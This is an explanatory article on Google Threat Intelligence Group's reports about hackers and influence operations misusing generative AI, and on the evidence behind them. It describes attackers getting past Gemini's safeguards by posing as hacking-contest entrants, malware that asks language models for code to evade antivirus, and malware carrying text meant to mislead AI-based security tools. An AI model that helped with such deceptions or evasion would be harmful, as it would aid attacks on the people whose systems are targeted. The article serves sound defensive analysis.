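# Google Threat Intelligence Group and its reports on the misuse of generative AI

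## The unit, its evidence and what Google does with it

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the part of Google that tracks government-backed hackers, online criminals and covert influence campaigns. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it published six reports on how these groups use generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Much of the evidence comes from requests that attackers typed into Gemini, Google's large language model (LLM). Outside investigators cannot see these requests. Google makes the model, polices its use, decides what to publish about the abuse, and sells protection against the attackers it describes.

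### Two teams become one

Google formed GTIG in 2024 by merging its Threat Analysis Group (TAG) with Mandiant's intelligence staff. TAG tracked government-backed hackers, warned the Google users they targeted, and took down networks of fake accounts on platforms such as YouTube. Mandiant was an independent security company, known for investigating break-ins at other organisations, before Google bought it in 2022 for about $5.4 billion. In 2023 Mandiant's analysts wrote that attackers were interested in generative AI but still made limited use of it.

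Sandra Joyce runs the wider business as vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence. Joyce (2025) used that title when presenting the November 2025 findings to Google's corporate customers in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. GTIG's chief analyst is John Hultquist, whom ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes on the September 2026 report. Shane Huntley led TAG before the merger.

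The reports use standard security industry terms. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out hostile activity online. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a government-backed hacking group, and many have numbers, such as Russia's APT28 or Iran's APT42. The prefix UNC marks a cluster of related activity that GTIG has not yet merged into a named group. An information operation (IO) is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to influence an online audience.

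The six reports are:

- 29 January 2025: Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025).
- 5 November 2025: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), subtitled "Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools". All later reports keep the AI Threat Tracker name.
- 12 February 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use".
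- 11 May 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access".
- 8 September 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy".
- 16 November 2026: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". "Agentic" refers to AI agents, models set up to plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction.

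### How GTIG produces a finding

GTIG's analysts start with known attack groups, which they track by their infrastructure (the servers and web addresses they work from) and by what Google describes only as a wide variety of technical signals. They then look for the same signals in activity on Google's own services. A match ties use of Gemini to a particular group, and GTIG can read the prompts the group sent to the model. Human analysts do part of this reading, with help from an LLM.

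Finally, GTIG judges which part of the attack lifecycle the prompts served and how much the model helped. The lifecycle is the stages of a break-in, from researching a target to stealing or destroying data. GTIG calls it a "productivity gain" when AI lets attackers do faster what they could already do, and a "novel capability" when AI lets them do something they could not do before.

The order of these steps matters because many of the prompts would look innocent on their own. Google compared the requests of Chinese government-backed groups with those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine work. North Korean groups asked for cover letters and average salaries, as any job seeker might, and GTIG judged that this probably supported a known scheme to place workers under false identities in Western firms. In both cases, the requests were suspicious because of who made them. If GTIG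 ties an account to the wrong group, its conclusions from that account's prompts are wrong too. In January 2025, Google gave no error rate for matching accounts to groups or for the LLM's part in reading the prompts.

That first report was also narrow, covering the Gemini web application, which people use in a browser, but not the application programming interface (API), through which programs send requests. A Google spokesperson told the trade publication TechTarget, for its article *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, that the research took place during 2024, so the findings describe what attackers did with that year's models.

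From November 2025 GTIG drew on more kinds of evidence. It analysed malware samples, some of which send requests to an LLM while they run. It also tracked advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language criminal forums, a source it had covered briefly in January. By May 2026 Google listed Mandiant's investigations of break-ins first among its sources and Gemini second. CyberInsider lists a similar mix for the September 2026 report: Mandiant investigations, the tracking of known actors, and activity that Google's platform defences detected. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) credits the November 2026 findings to GTIG and Mandiant jointly.

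These sources differ in what they can prove. A malware sample shows what a program does, but usually not whether it ever harmed anyone, so GTIG has to infer the rest. In February 2026, it concluded that one developer or a small group was still testing an idea, because a single uploader had submitted many samples with small successive changes. Forum advertisements are weaker evidence, since sellers exaggerate. Google looked into one product advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI and found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini. An investigation of a real break-in is the best evidence of the three because it records what attackers did inside a victim's network, but it covers only break-ins that somebody noticed and called Mandiant about.

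The strongest findings combine evidence of what an actor asked Gemini with evidence of what it did elsewhere. In late 2025 GTIG saw one actor use Gemini to look for particular email accounts, and shortly afterwards saw the same actor send phishing messages (fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or plant malware) to all of them. The phishing showed why the actor was interested in those people, which the prompts alone would not have done.

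### What the method misses

Since GTIG starts from groups it already knows, an attacker who shows no familiar signs looks like any other Gemini user. Careful attackers are the most likely to go unnoticed, so the Gemini evidence probably over-represents careless ones. The problem may be growing, since in May 2026 Google described attackers who pool many accounts and route their requests through intermediaries, which hides who sent them.

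Gemini's records also don't show what attackers ask other companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations on its own model, Claude, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations fall into seven areas of harm, including cyber operations and fraud, and GTIG could not have found the exchanges with Claude in its own logs. Malware samples and Mandiant's investigations fill some of this gap because they can reveal a call to any company's model. Google describes the September and November 2026 reports as covering non-Google tools as well as Gemini. But the samples and investigations cover individual cases, so they cannot show how common it is for attackers to use other companies' models.

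There is also no company record of what attackers do with models they run on their own machines. GTIG met this problem in its first report, when it found little use of Gemini by Russian groups. Google suggested that the groups might be avoiding Western platforms for fear of monitoring, using Russian AI products or privately hosted models, or preferring another Western model. It did not choose among these explanations, and could not have done so from Gemini data, which does not show whether the groups were using other AI heavily.

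Even within Gemini, the figures in the January 2025 report are hard to use, because Google published shares without totals. Iranian groups, for instance, accounted for three quarters of all prompts from IO actors. That could mean 300 prompts out of 400, which a small office could produce in a few days, or 300,000 out of 400,000.

A group's share of use can rise while its actual use falls. If Iranian groups sent 600 of 1,000 prompts one year and 300 of 400 the next, their share would rise from 60% to 75% while their use fell by half. Google also published counts of groups, but these don't measure the amount of use either, since a group that asked one question counts as much as one that used Gemini every day. The shares show who used Gemini most among the actors GTIG could identify, but not how large the threat is or whether it is growing.

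### From a finding to a safeguard

Once GTIG has linked accounts to an attacker, Google disables them, along with any software projects the attacker has set up on its services. GTIG also passes its observations to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which uses them to change the classifiers that detect harmful requests and answers, and to train Gemini further so that it refuses similar requests. SecurityBrief US reports that Google took the same steps in the September 2026 cases and also applied what it learned to its internal security controls.

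These measures work at different speeds. Gemini can refuse a request immediately, but Google generally closes an account only after GTIG has detected the misuse. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* points out that this gives attackers time to get something useful. Google can act faster against some patterns. In February 2026 it described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy Gemini's reasoning ability, and said that its systems had recognised the attack in real time. The number of prompts makes such a campaign easier to detect than a spy who asks a few ordinary programming questions.

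Retraining has a limit because the model mostly has only the words of a request, while GTIG knows who is asking. In November 2025 Google described a China-linked actor who was refused help by Gemini, then got it by claiming to be a contestant in a hacking competition. Google acknowledged that the same questions from a real contestant would be harmless. Training the model to refuse all such questions would turn away students and security professionals. Closing attackers' accounts avoids that problem, but they can open new ones, and by May 2026 GTIG was seeing attackers try to automate account creation.

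Google has said little about how well the loop works. It wrote in February 2026 that the changes enable Gemini to refuse such requests in future. But it did not publish refusal rates from before and after a change, or say how often a banned group came back, either then or in May.

Google classes some of what GTIG finds under its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a guide to building and running AI systems safely that includes a list of risks. The January 2025 report describes two ways an attacker can misuse AI. The first is to use an LLM to speed up an ordinary campaign, for example by having it draft phishing messages. The second, which SAIF's list covers, is to get a model or an AI agent to do the damage itself, such as finding a user's private data and sending it out. At the time, GTIG had seen no original or persistent attempts of the second kind, only some unsuccessful jailbreaks (prompts meant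 to make a model ignore its safety training), which the attackers had mostly copied from public sources.

By May 2026, GTIG was classifying real incidents in which criminals had tampered with software that AI systems depend on. It placed them under two SAIF headings. "Insecure Integrated Component" means that a compromised outside component undermines the system that includes it. "Rogue Actions" means that an AI system with broad permissions runs unauthorised commands or gives away passwords and keys. The labels are useful for choosing a remedy, since a company should address the first risk by checking where its components come from and the second by restricting what its AI system may do. For attackers' more conventional techniques, GTIG uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the non-profit MITRE.

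### From real misuse to a test of the model

GTIG's records also shaped how Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous skills. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that sophisticated attacks have been rare partly because some stages take months of expert work, and that the main danger of AI is that it could greatly reduce that work. A test should therefore measure how much a model lowers an attacker's costs. They compare this to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of groceries.

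The researchers built the basket of attacks from more than 12,000 real instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks that GTIG had catalogued, along with Mandiant's records of break-ins and a public database of major incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws that the maker does not know about and has not fixed. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that took attackers the most time, effort or skill, using Mandiant's data and a survey in which experts estimated how demanding the stages of past attacks were relative to one another. They matched these bottlenecks with 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside testing company. The challenges had never been public, so the model was unlikely to have been trained on them.

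In each challenge the model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system, with at most 30 moves of one command each. The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Solved | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (checks that the model can follow instructions) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 28 |
| Hard | 1 | 12 |

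The model did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40%. It managed 30% in malware development, about 11% in gathering information and about 6% in exploiting flaws. It often made small syntax errors that ruined long sequences of commands, or repeated generic strategies with minor variations. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could help attackers work faster and at larger scale, but could not give them breakthrough capabilities. They also argued that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion, where this model did better.

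The second conclusion has held up better than the first. The scores belong to one model from early 2025 and don't show what attackers can do with the models of late 2026. The 50 challenges are spread over several skills, so one or two more solutions would noticeably change the percentages. The framework sets out to measure cost, but its headline results are solve rates, so readers can only infer the hours or money saved.

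The figure of 12,000 is the closest Google has come to publishing the total missing from its January 2025 report, but it does not make the shares in that report easier to interpret. The paper does not define an "instance", which might be a prompt, a conversation or a whole project, and does not break the number down by country or group. The misuse data also has the same blind spots as the report. It came from what known groups did with Gemini, so a technique that attackers practise only on private models would have had less chance of influencing the test.

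### Google's commercial interest

Google sells the kind of work GTIG does. Mandiant's consultants investigate break-ins for paying clients, and Google Threat Intelligence is a commercial platform that gives customers information about attackers. Each of the four 2026 reports has an invitation above its text to book a demonstration of the platform. On the day the last one came out, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a security product based on Gemini. The February and May reports also advertise Google's defensive AI, including Big Sleep, an agent that searches software for flaws.

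Google gains as a security vendor when attackers look formidable, and as the maker of Gemini when Gemini looks hard to abuse. A report in which attackers become more dangerous while Gemini keeps refusing them would serve both interests. Google has nevertheless published cases that embarrass it. In one, Gemini helped a person who was posing as a contestant. In another, a criminal campaign got around the safety rules of several chatbots, including Gemini, and used their chat-sharing pages to trick people into installing malware.

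Although the reports also serve as advertising, they give readers details of cases from records that nobody outside Google can search. With the February 2026 report, GTIG also released technical indicators, which are traces that defenders can look for in their own networks, free to registered users of its platform. Outsiders can check some of the claims about malware by obtaining a sample and analysing it themselves. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET have each reported on a program that GTIG also analysed. Outsiders can't check the claims about prompts this way, because only Google has the accounts, the signals that tie them to a group, and the full text of what the attackers asked.

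## Attackers who use AI as an assistant

In May 2026 Google wrote that the attackers in GTIG's reports, like ordinary users, most often asked AI for help with research and technical problems. In its January 2025 report, GTIG counted the groups that used Gemini and described what each country's hackers wanted from it, which provides a baseline for judging what has changed.

### The baseline of January 2025

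GTIG found APT groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, and Google gave details for four of those countries:

| Country | APT groups | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Over 10 | Research on defence organisations and known software flaws; phishing material |
| China | Over 20 | Research on US targets; help with getting deeper into a network after a break-in |
| North Korea | 9 | Research on companies; code; job applications |
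| Russia | 3 | Rewriting and explaining existing malware |

The total in SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* is accurate but low. The four countries in the table account for at least 44 groups, and the total would pass 60 even if every other country had only one.

Iranian groups used Gemini the most, and APT42 accounted for over 30% of Iranian use. APT42 used it to research policy and defence experts, write messages on cybersecurity themes, tailor material to a US defence organisation and translate text into fluent English. It also asked for help preparing a training course on how attack teams can use AI. Google says all this reflects the group's focus on phishing, but also says that most of APT42's efforts went into researching publicly known software flaws. Without totals, it is hard to tell which mattered more. Other Iranian groups asked about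 drones, satellite jamming and Israel's missile defences.

Chinese groups often asked Gemini what to do once they were inside a network. One wanted to install an email add-in on every computer without the users noticing, and to find the administrators' machines. Others researched the US military and looked up the web domains of targets in eight countries, most of them government agencies. Gemini did not help one group reverse-engineer a commercial security product. APT41 asked about the systems that Gemini runs on and got only public information.

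North Korean groups researched cryptocurrency, South Korean nuclear plants, and companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries. One group repeatedly asked for code to record from a webcam, and Google thought the repetition might reflect frustration with the answers.

Most requests from the three Russian groups looked benign, but one group asked Gemini to rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language, add encryption to some code and explain how a piece of malicious code worked. Google had suggested that Russian groups might be using other models. GTIG found some evidence of this in June 2025, when it saw APT28 using PROMPTSTEAL, malware that queries another company's model. This evidence covers only one group and one program, so it doesn't explain what the other groups were doing.

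### The job applicants from North Korea

North Korea places people in freelance and full-time technical jobs at Western companies under false identities, and their wages go to the regime. According to Google, the scheme involves thousands of workers and has affected hundreds of companies in the United States.

Suppose one of these workers wants a job at an American software company. They might ask Gemini about openings on LinkedIn and the average salary, so that they can request a believable amount. They could then give it the job description and ask for a cover letter or, for freelance work, a proposal. GTIG saw one North Korean group make all these kinds of request. A graduate looking for a first job might make the same ones, so there is no reason for Gemini to refuse them. The answers are harmless too, because the deception is in applying under a false name.

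The requests were recognizable as suspicious only because they were matched to a known North Korean group, and they do not show whether anyone sent the applications or got a job. GTIG had some supporting evidence from outside Gemini. North Korean IT workers had accounts with AI writing assistants and with a company that hires people to train AI models. One suspected worker's profile photo closely resembled several pictures on the internet, which suggested somebody had manipulated it.

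AI mostly helps the workers write fluent English, which matters because clumsy writing could give them away. Training Gemini to refuse to write cover letters would not solve the problem, so employers still have to check who their applicants are.

Google reported in February 2026 that another North Korean group, UNC2970, had by late 2025 used Gemini to look up technical roles and salaries at major cybersecurity and defence companies. The group's members pose as corporate recruiters, and this information would make their fake job offers more convincing.

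### From research to attack

GTIG's January 2025 report showed that a North Korean group had researched some of the organisations it also tried to attack. Google went further in February 2026, describing two cases in which the research came before the attack.

UNC6418, which GTIG has not linked to any country, used Gemini to look up email accounts and then targeted all of them in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on individuals, including people in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. GTIG saw no attack that followed directly from this research, but Temp.HEX soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign.

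The evidence on UNC6418 is much stronger, because it attacked the same accounts it had researched. Temp.HEX was already interested in Pakistan and might have picked similar targets without AI. Neither case shows whether the attacks worked, or how much longer the research would have taken with an ordinary search engine.

Attackers were also using AI more to deceive their targets. APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. Google describes a wider shift towards "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over several messages before the attacker sends anything harmful. Language models also remove the bad grammar and odd phrasing that many people have learned to recognise as signs of phishing.

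Google reported in November 2025 that UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, had used Gemini to write work excuses and requests to reschedule meetings in Spanish. Separately, the group used fake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to get its targets to install malware. By May 2026, GTIG had seen one attacker research a prominent target by trying to identify the exact make and model of the target's computer and asking for photos of the person using it.

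Some groups came to rely on Gemini for long projects. UNC795 used it several days a week throughout its operations to fix code and do research. CyberScoop calls the group North Korean, but Google places it in China. APT42 tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions, such as who owns a phone number or where somebody has travelled, from databases of sensitive personal information. Such a tool would help a government with surveillance as well as hacking.

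Early attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards failed, but some later ones, in which attackers gave false reasons for asking, succeeded.

Using a company's model also puts attackers at risk, because it exposes their work to that company. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group, had begun to write its own malware instead of relying on public tools. It asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used the mistake to disrupt the wider campaign.

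### Information operations

In its January 2025 report, GTIG counted 15 information operations (IO) groups that used Gemini: eight linked to Iran, four to Russia and three to China. The Iranian groups sent three quarters of the prompts. They used Gemini to translate articles, rewrite text in a particular tone, and write headlines that would attract readers and rank well in search engines.

DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China network, is the most prolific information operations (IO) actor that GTIG tracks. It accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese groups' activity. Iranian groups sent about three quarters of all IO prompts, so DRAGONBRIDGE can have sent no more than about a fifth of the total. It mostly did research, with a focus on the United States and Taiwan, and asked for articles in only a handful of cases.

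Half of the Russian activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, an actor linked to a consulting firm that works for the Russian government. About another 40% came from actors associated with organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin once controlled. Russian groups also asked about tools for building chatbots, which Google thought might indicate an interest in AI systems of their own.

In November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, Google repeated that AI had produced no breakthrough for information operations. Each time, it added that GTIG had not found the Gemini-written articles in circulation. This makes the finding less reassuring, because GTIG cannot measure the effect of articles it has not found, and text copied out of Gemini and posted from an unknown account would be hard to recognise.

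DRAGONBRIDGE has used AI-generated news presenters in YouTube videos since 2022, but the videos did not attract significantly more engagement from real viewers. This is the best evidence on how audiences responded to AI content, though it covers only one network on one platform, using the video tools of 2022 to 2024.

The May 2026 report does describe some progress by IO actors. They seemed to be getting better at building software for their own work, and more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political subjects. In Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, the makers added false footage to real news videos, with a voice that sounded like the original journalist. GTIG suspected voice cloning because the match was so close. It found the videos by monitoring the open internet, where any effect on the public would also have to appear.

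By September 2026, Iranian actors were using language models to create more realistic portraits for fake social media accounts, Kahan (2026) reports in a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet. The models wrote detailed instructions for image generators, including the lighting and skin texture, and the resulting portraits looked like photographs. The actors also told models to play experts, such as energy analysts, when shaping messages. Realistic portraits make fake accounts harder to spot, but they do not make people believe what the accounts post.

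### The underground market

Criminals can buy access to chatbots whose sellers claim to have removed the safeguards. In 2023 and 2024, GTIG saw sellers on underground forums advertise models with no restrictions on writing malware. By November 2025, Google judged that the market had matured. Sellers offered single products for several stages of an attack, and they advertised almost every notable product as useful for phishing. Some advertised fake images for getting past the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers. The pricing resembled that of ordinary software. Many free versions contained advertisements, and subscribers got extra features.

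Xanthorox's seller promised a self-hosted AI that could produce malware, ransomware and phishing material on its own. In fact, it ran on Gemini and other commercial models, and the seller had built it by connecting existing products with open-source software. Google closed the accounts and projects it had identified behind the service, and concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and depend on those of established companies. One product is weak evidence for a whole market, but this dependence gives AI companies some control because they can cut off services that run on their models.

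Services like Xanthorox need API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model and tell the provider whom to bill. This demand gives criminals a reason to steal keys. They take them from badly protected software and resell them, and the owners pay for the buyers' use.

Other criminals use commercial AI tools to build things faster. In November 2025 GTIG identified COINBAIT, a set of web pages that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange to collect passwords. Its code contained traces of a commercial service that builds applications from written descriptions, as well as the unusually wordy messages that language models tend to write. GTIG linked part of the activity to UNC5356, a group that targets customers of financial companies by text message and phone. It also saw signs that several groups might be using COINBAIT as a paid service.

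Criminals also exploit AI's popularity. In the campaign that used chatbots' sharing pages, which GTIG first saw in December 2025, victims thought they were following a chatbot's advice on a common computer problem, but they were installing malware that steals browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. UNC6032 used AI only as bait. It set up websites that posed as AI tools and gave malware to people who wanted to try them. Safeguards on a model cannot prevent that kind of attack, because the fake tool does not need a model.

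### Copying Gemini

Some people tried to copy Gemini itself, using a method Google calls distillation. The copier sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a second model to respond in the same way. This costs far less than developing a model from scratch. Developers often use distillation legitimately, and Google sells services for it, but copying Gemini without permission breaks Google's terms of service.

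In the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, the copiers tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Gemini reasons through a problem before it replies, and users normally see only a summary of that reasoning. The prompts covered so many kinds of task that Google thought the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems protected the full reasoning, and the company says some of its defences can also make a copied model perform worse.

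The attempts to copy Gemini came from private companies and researchers around the world. In 2025, GTIG did not see any of the APT or IO groups it tracks attack a leading AI model directly. Google acknowledged that copying does not usually endanger ordinary users, so the main harm is to Google's own business. Google also raised the risk that someone could copy a model's programming skill without its safeguards, but gave no example of this happening.

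### More than a productivity gain?

In January 2025 Google concluded that AI was making attackers more productive but that they were not yet using it to develop novel capabilities. It changed its view on novel capabilities in November 2025 because of malware that calls an AI model while running. But it continued to describe most cases of attackers using AI as an assistant as productivity gains, and in February 2026 it still saw no breakthrough by APT or IO groups.

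Other AI companies had reported similar findings. SC Media described the January 2025 finding as consistent with a 2024 report by Microsoft and OpenAI, which also covered Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. In February 2026 The Record wrote that Google's latest findings mirrored much of what several AI companies had reported over the previous two years. This agreement lends the findings some support, because the companies observe different models. But like Google, they can't see how attackers use privately run models, and they have an interest in showing that safeguards work.

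The agreement had begun to weaken by then. CyberScoop pointed out in February 2026 that no state group had used Gemini to automate large parts of an attack, whereas Anthropic had identified a Chinese government-backed campaign that used AI this way in 2025. GTIG's John Hultquist told The Record that countries were hard to compare, because Iran and North Korea had adopted AI early to deceive people, while Chinese groups were developing various uses for AI agents.

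By September 2026, the descriptions were much stronger. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes that Anthropic's report shows AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. Townsend (2026) covered GTIG's own September report under a similar headline, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

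Better models explain part of the change, since the January 2025 findings describe what attackers did in 2024. The rest may come from how Google uses the word "novel". In November 2025 Google described a suspected Chinese actor who used Gemini to work on cloud systems and other technology that the actor did not know well. If the actor could not have done this work without Gemini, it gained a new capability. Google classed the case as a productivity gain, apparently because other attackers already had those skills. If so, AI could turn thousands of amateurs into competent hackers without producing what Google calls a novel capability, though the harm to their victims would be the same.

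## Malware that calls a language model

The malware that led Google to change its view in November 2025 gets some of its instructions from an LLM. Ordinary malware already contains the commands for finding, copying or encrypting files when it reaches the victim's computer. In the new kind, the attacker replaces some commands with a written description of what they should do. The program sends the description to a model and runs the code it gets back.

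### Why attackers might want this, and where it breaks

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, which are patterns of code from previously analysed malware. If a model writes new harmful code on each computer, there may be no fixed pattern to match. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at New York University (NYU) to test this idea. The prototype produced different code each time it ran, and its file contained requests in ordinary language instead of the finished malicious code found in earlier ransomware.

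But the file still needs the description, the code that contacts the model and usually an API key. These parts stay the same, so defenders can write signatures for them. The requests also cross the network, where they may stand out if the program has no obvious reason to use an AI service. If the provider cancels the key or closes the account, the malware loses every function that relies on the model.

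Raz and colleagues used openly available models partly because they expected commercial providers to block their requests and suspend their accounts. An attacker can run such a model on a private server, where no AI company can cut it off. The malware then has to contact that server, and defenders can block the server's address as they would for ordinary malware. Malware could avoid the network altogether by including its own model, but Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed example of this in public reporting.

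The model's answers are also unreliable. It may refuse a request or write code that fails on a particular computer, and the attacker is not there to correct it. Even the openly available models in the NYU experiment refused a few requests.

### The five families of November 2025

Google listed five malware families with what it called novel AI capabilities:

| Family | Function | Role of AI | Status according to Google |
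|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Contains text meant to get past AI-based security products | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy and tries to spread | Requests new versions of its own code from Gemini | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Steals and encrypts files for ransom | Gets code from a model as it runs | Experimental |
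| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | Gets commands from a model as it runs | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals developers' access credentials | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |

Unlike the other four, FRUITSHELL does not query an LLM, according to Google's description. The text it contains matters only if a defender uses an LLM to examine the program.

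QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that the victim has already installed, so the attacker needs no account with an AI company and no key that the company could cancel. The requests come from a program that the victim may use every day. QUIETVAULT can steal credentials without these tools and uses them only to widen its search.

### PROMPTFLUX, which could not yet rewrite itself

GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. Its developer wanted it to periodically request new code from Gemini to help it evade antivirus software. One version contained instructions for Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour, including the instructions for the next rewrite. If this worked, an antivirus signature for one copy might not detect the next.

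However, the developer had switched off the function that would have let PROMPTFLUX update itself. The program recorded Gemini's answers in a file and limited how often it contacted Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network. The summary table nevertheless says that PROMPTFLUX "achieves" self-rewriting through Gemini, which overstates what the malware could do.

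Google did not link the program to a known group, but the file names resembled those that financially motivated criminals use to trick a wide range of people. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, which was easy because the malware depended on Google's own model.

Tony Gee, an expert interviewed by Assured Intelligence (2025), said that PROMPTFLUX "doesn't work" because Gemini lacks the knowledge to evade antivirus software. This objection would still apply even if the developer switched on the update function, because Gemini would have to write code that both ran correctly and escaped detection each time it rewrote the malware.

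### PROMPTSTEAL and the attribution to APT28

PROMPTSTEAL is much better evidence of real use, because Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found it in an attack and named it LAMEHUG. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), the team learned on 10 July 2025 of emails to Ukrainian executive authorities with an attachment that contained the malware. The emails appeared to come from a ministry representative, but the attackers had sent them from a compromised account.

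Once installed, the program queried Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model, for commands to collect details of the computer and copy documents from common folders. It reached the model through Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, and then sent the collected data to the attackers. CERT-UA found at least two other versions, which differed in how they sent out the data. Google names the same model and describes the same functions. It adds that the malware posed as an image generator and probably used stolen Hugging Face credentials, and that later samples were better disguised.

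CERT-UA linked the activity to APT28 with "moderate confidence", while Google named APT28 without qualification. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian state service that runs CERT-UA, kept CERT-UA's qualification in its text but not in its title. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA had not explained its reasoning. Google did not explain its reasoning either.

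Google's certainty should not count as independent confirmation, because Google published its account four months after CERT-UA and did not say which evidence was its own. Google may still have had better evidence. It says GTIG identified APT28 using the malware in June, before CERT-UA received its first report, so the two teams may have reached the same conclusion separately.

In PROMPTSTEAL, the attackers had decided in advance what the program should collect, and the model only turned their description into commands. A competent programmer could have written those commands into the malware. This is a more modest role than Joyce described when writing that the new malware could take commands from AI models in place of the attackers' own servers. Using a model may have made the file harder to recognise, but it also made the malware depend on an outside service. Neither Google nor CERT-UA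 gives the number of infected computers or shows that ordinary malware would have done worse.

### PROMPTLOCK came from a university

The security company ESET announced PROMPTLOCK in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It had found samples on VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning site, but had not seen the program in any attack. *Ransomware 3.0* describes a research prototype built at New York University (NYU). On 3 September, ESET (2025) added that the NYU researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the NYU team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal. In *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, NYU's engineering school also identifies the PROMPTLOCK in Google's report as its own.

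The prototype examined a computer, found valuable files, attacked them and wrote a ransom note. Raz and colleagues tested it in settings modelled on personal computers, company systems and embedded devices, and showed that openly available models could write working parts for such an attack. But they assumed that the attacker had already got the program onto the victim's machine. They also left out spreading to other computers and evading security software, which are among the harder parts of a real attack.

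Google published its list two months after ESET's correction. It accurately labelled PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept, but put it under a heading about threat actors developing new capabilities and did not mention the university. The omission matters because an academic prototype shows what is possible, but is not evidence of what criminals are doing.

### A "new operational phase"?

Google opened the November 2025 report by saying that attackers were deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations, and that this marked "a new operational phase of AI abuse". The report's table supports a narrower claim. Of the five families it lists, only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT both called a model and had been observed by GTIG in operations. GTIG had also observed FRUITSHELL in operations, but it did not call a model. The other two were experimental, and one of those was a university project.

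Two cases are enough to show that attackers had begun to use the technique, but not that it had become common or that it helped them. The cases also don't fit easily with GTIG's own definition of a novel capability, since stealing documents and passwords is old and only the way the malware got its commands was new. Google seems to have used the word "novel" more loosely for malware than for the Chinese actor who used Gemini to work on unfamiliar technology.

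Google's other statements on the same day were milder. Joyce wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, and Google (2025) also wrote of experimenting in a summary on its main blog. In the report, GTIG called the malware "nascent" and the experimental techniques an "early indicator" of future attacks. GTIG therefore held that the technique had reached real operations and would spread, though much of it did not yet work.

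Some of the press coverage omitted this qualification. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) announced self-evolving malware in its headline, although PROMPTFLUX, the family meant to evolve, could not yet do so. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack, nearly four months after CERT-UA had described LAMEHUG. Google had claimed only that this was the first case GTIG itself had observed. ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* played down the threat, stressing that some of the programs were ineffective.

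### The case against the alarm

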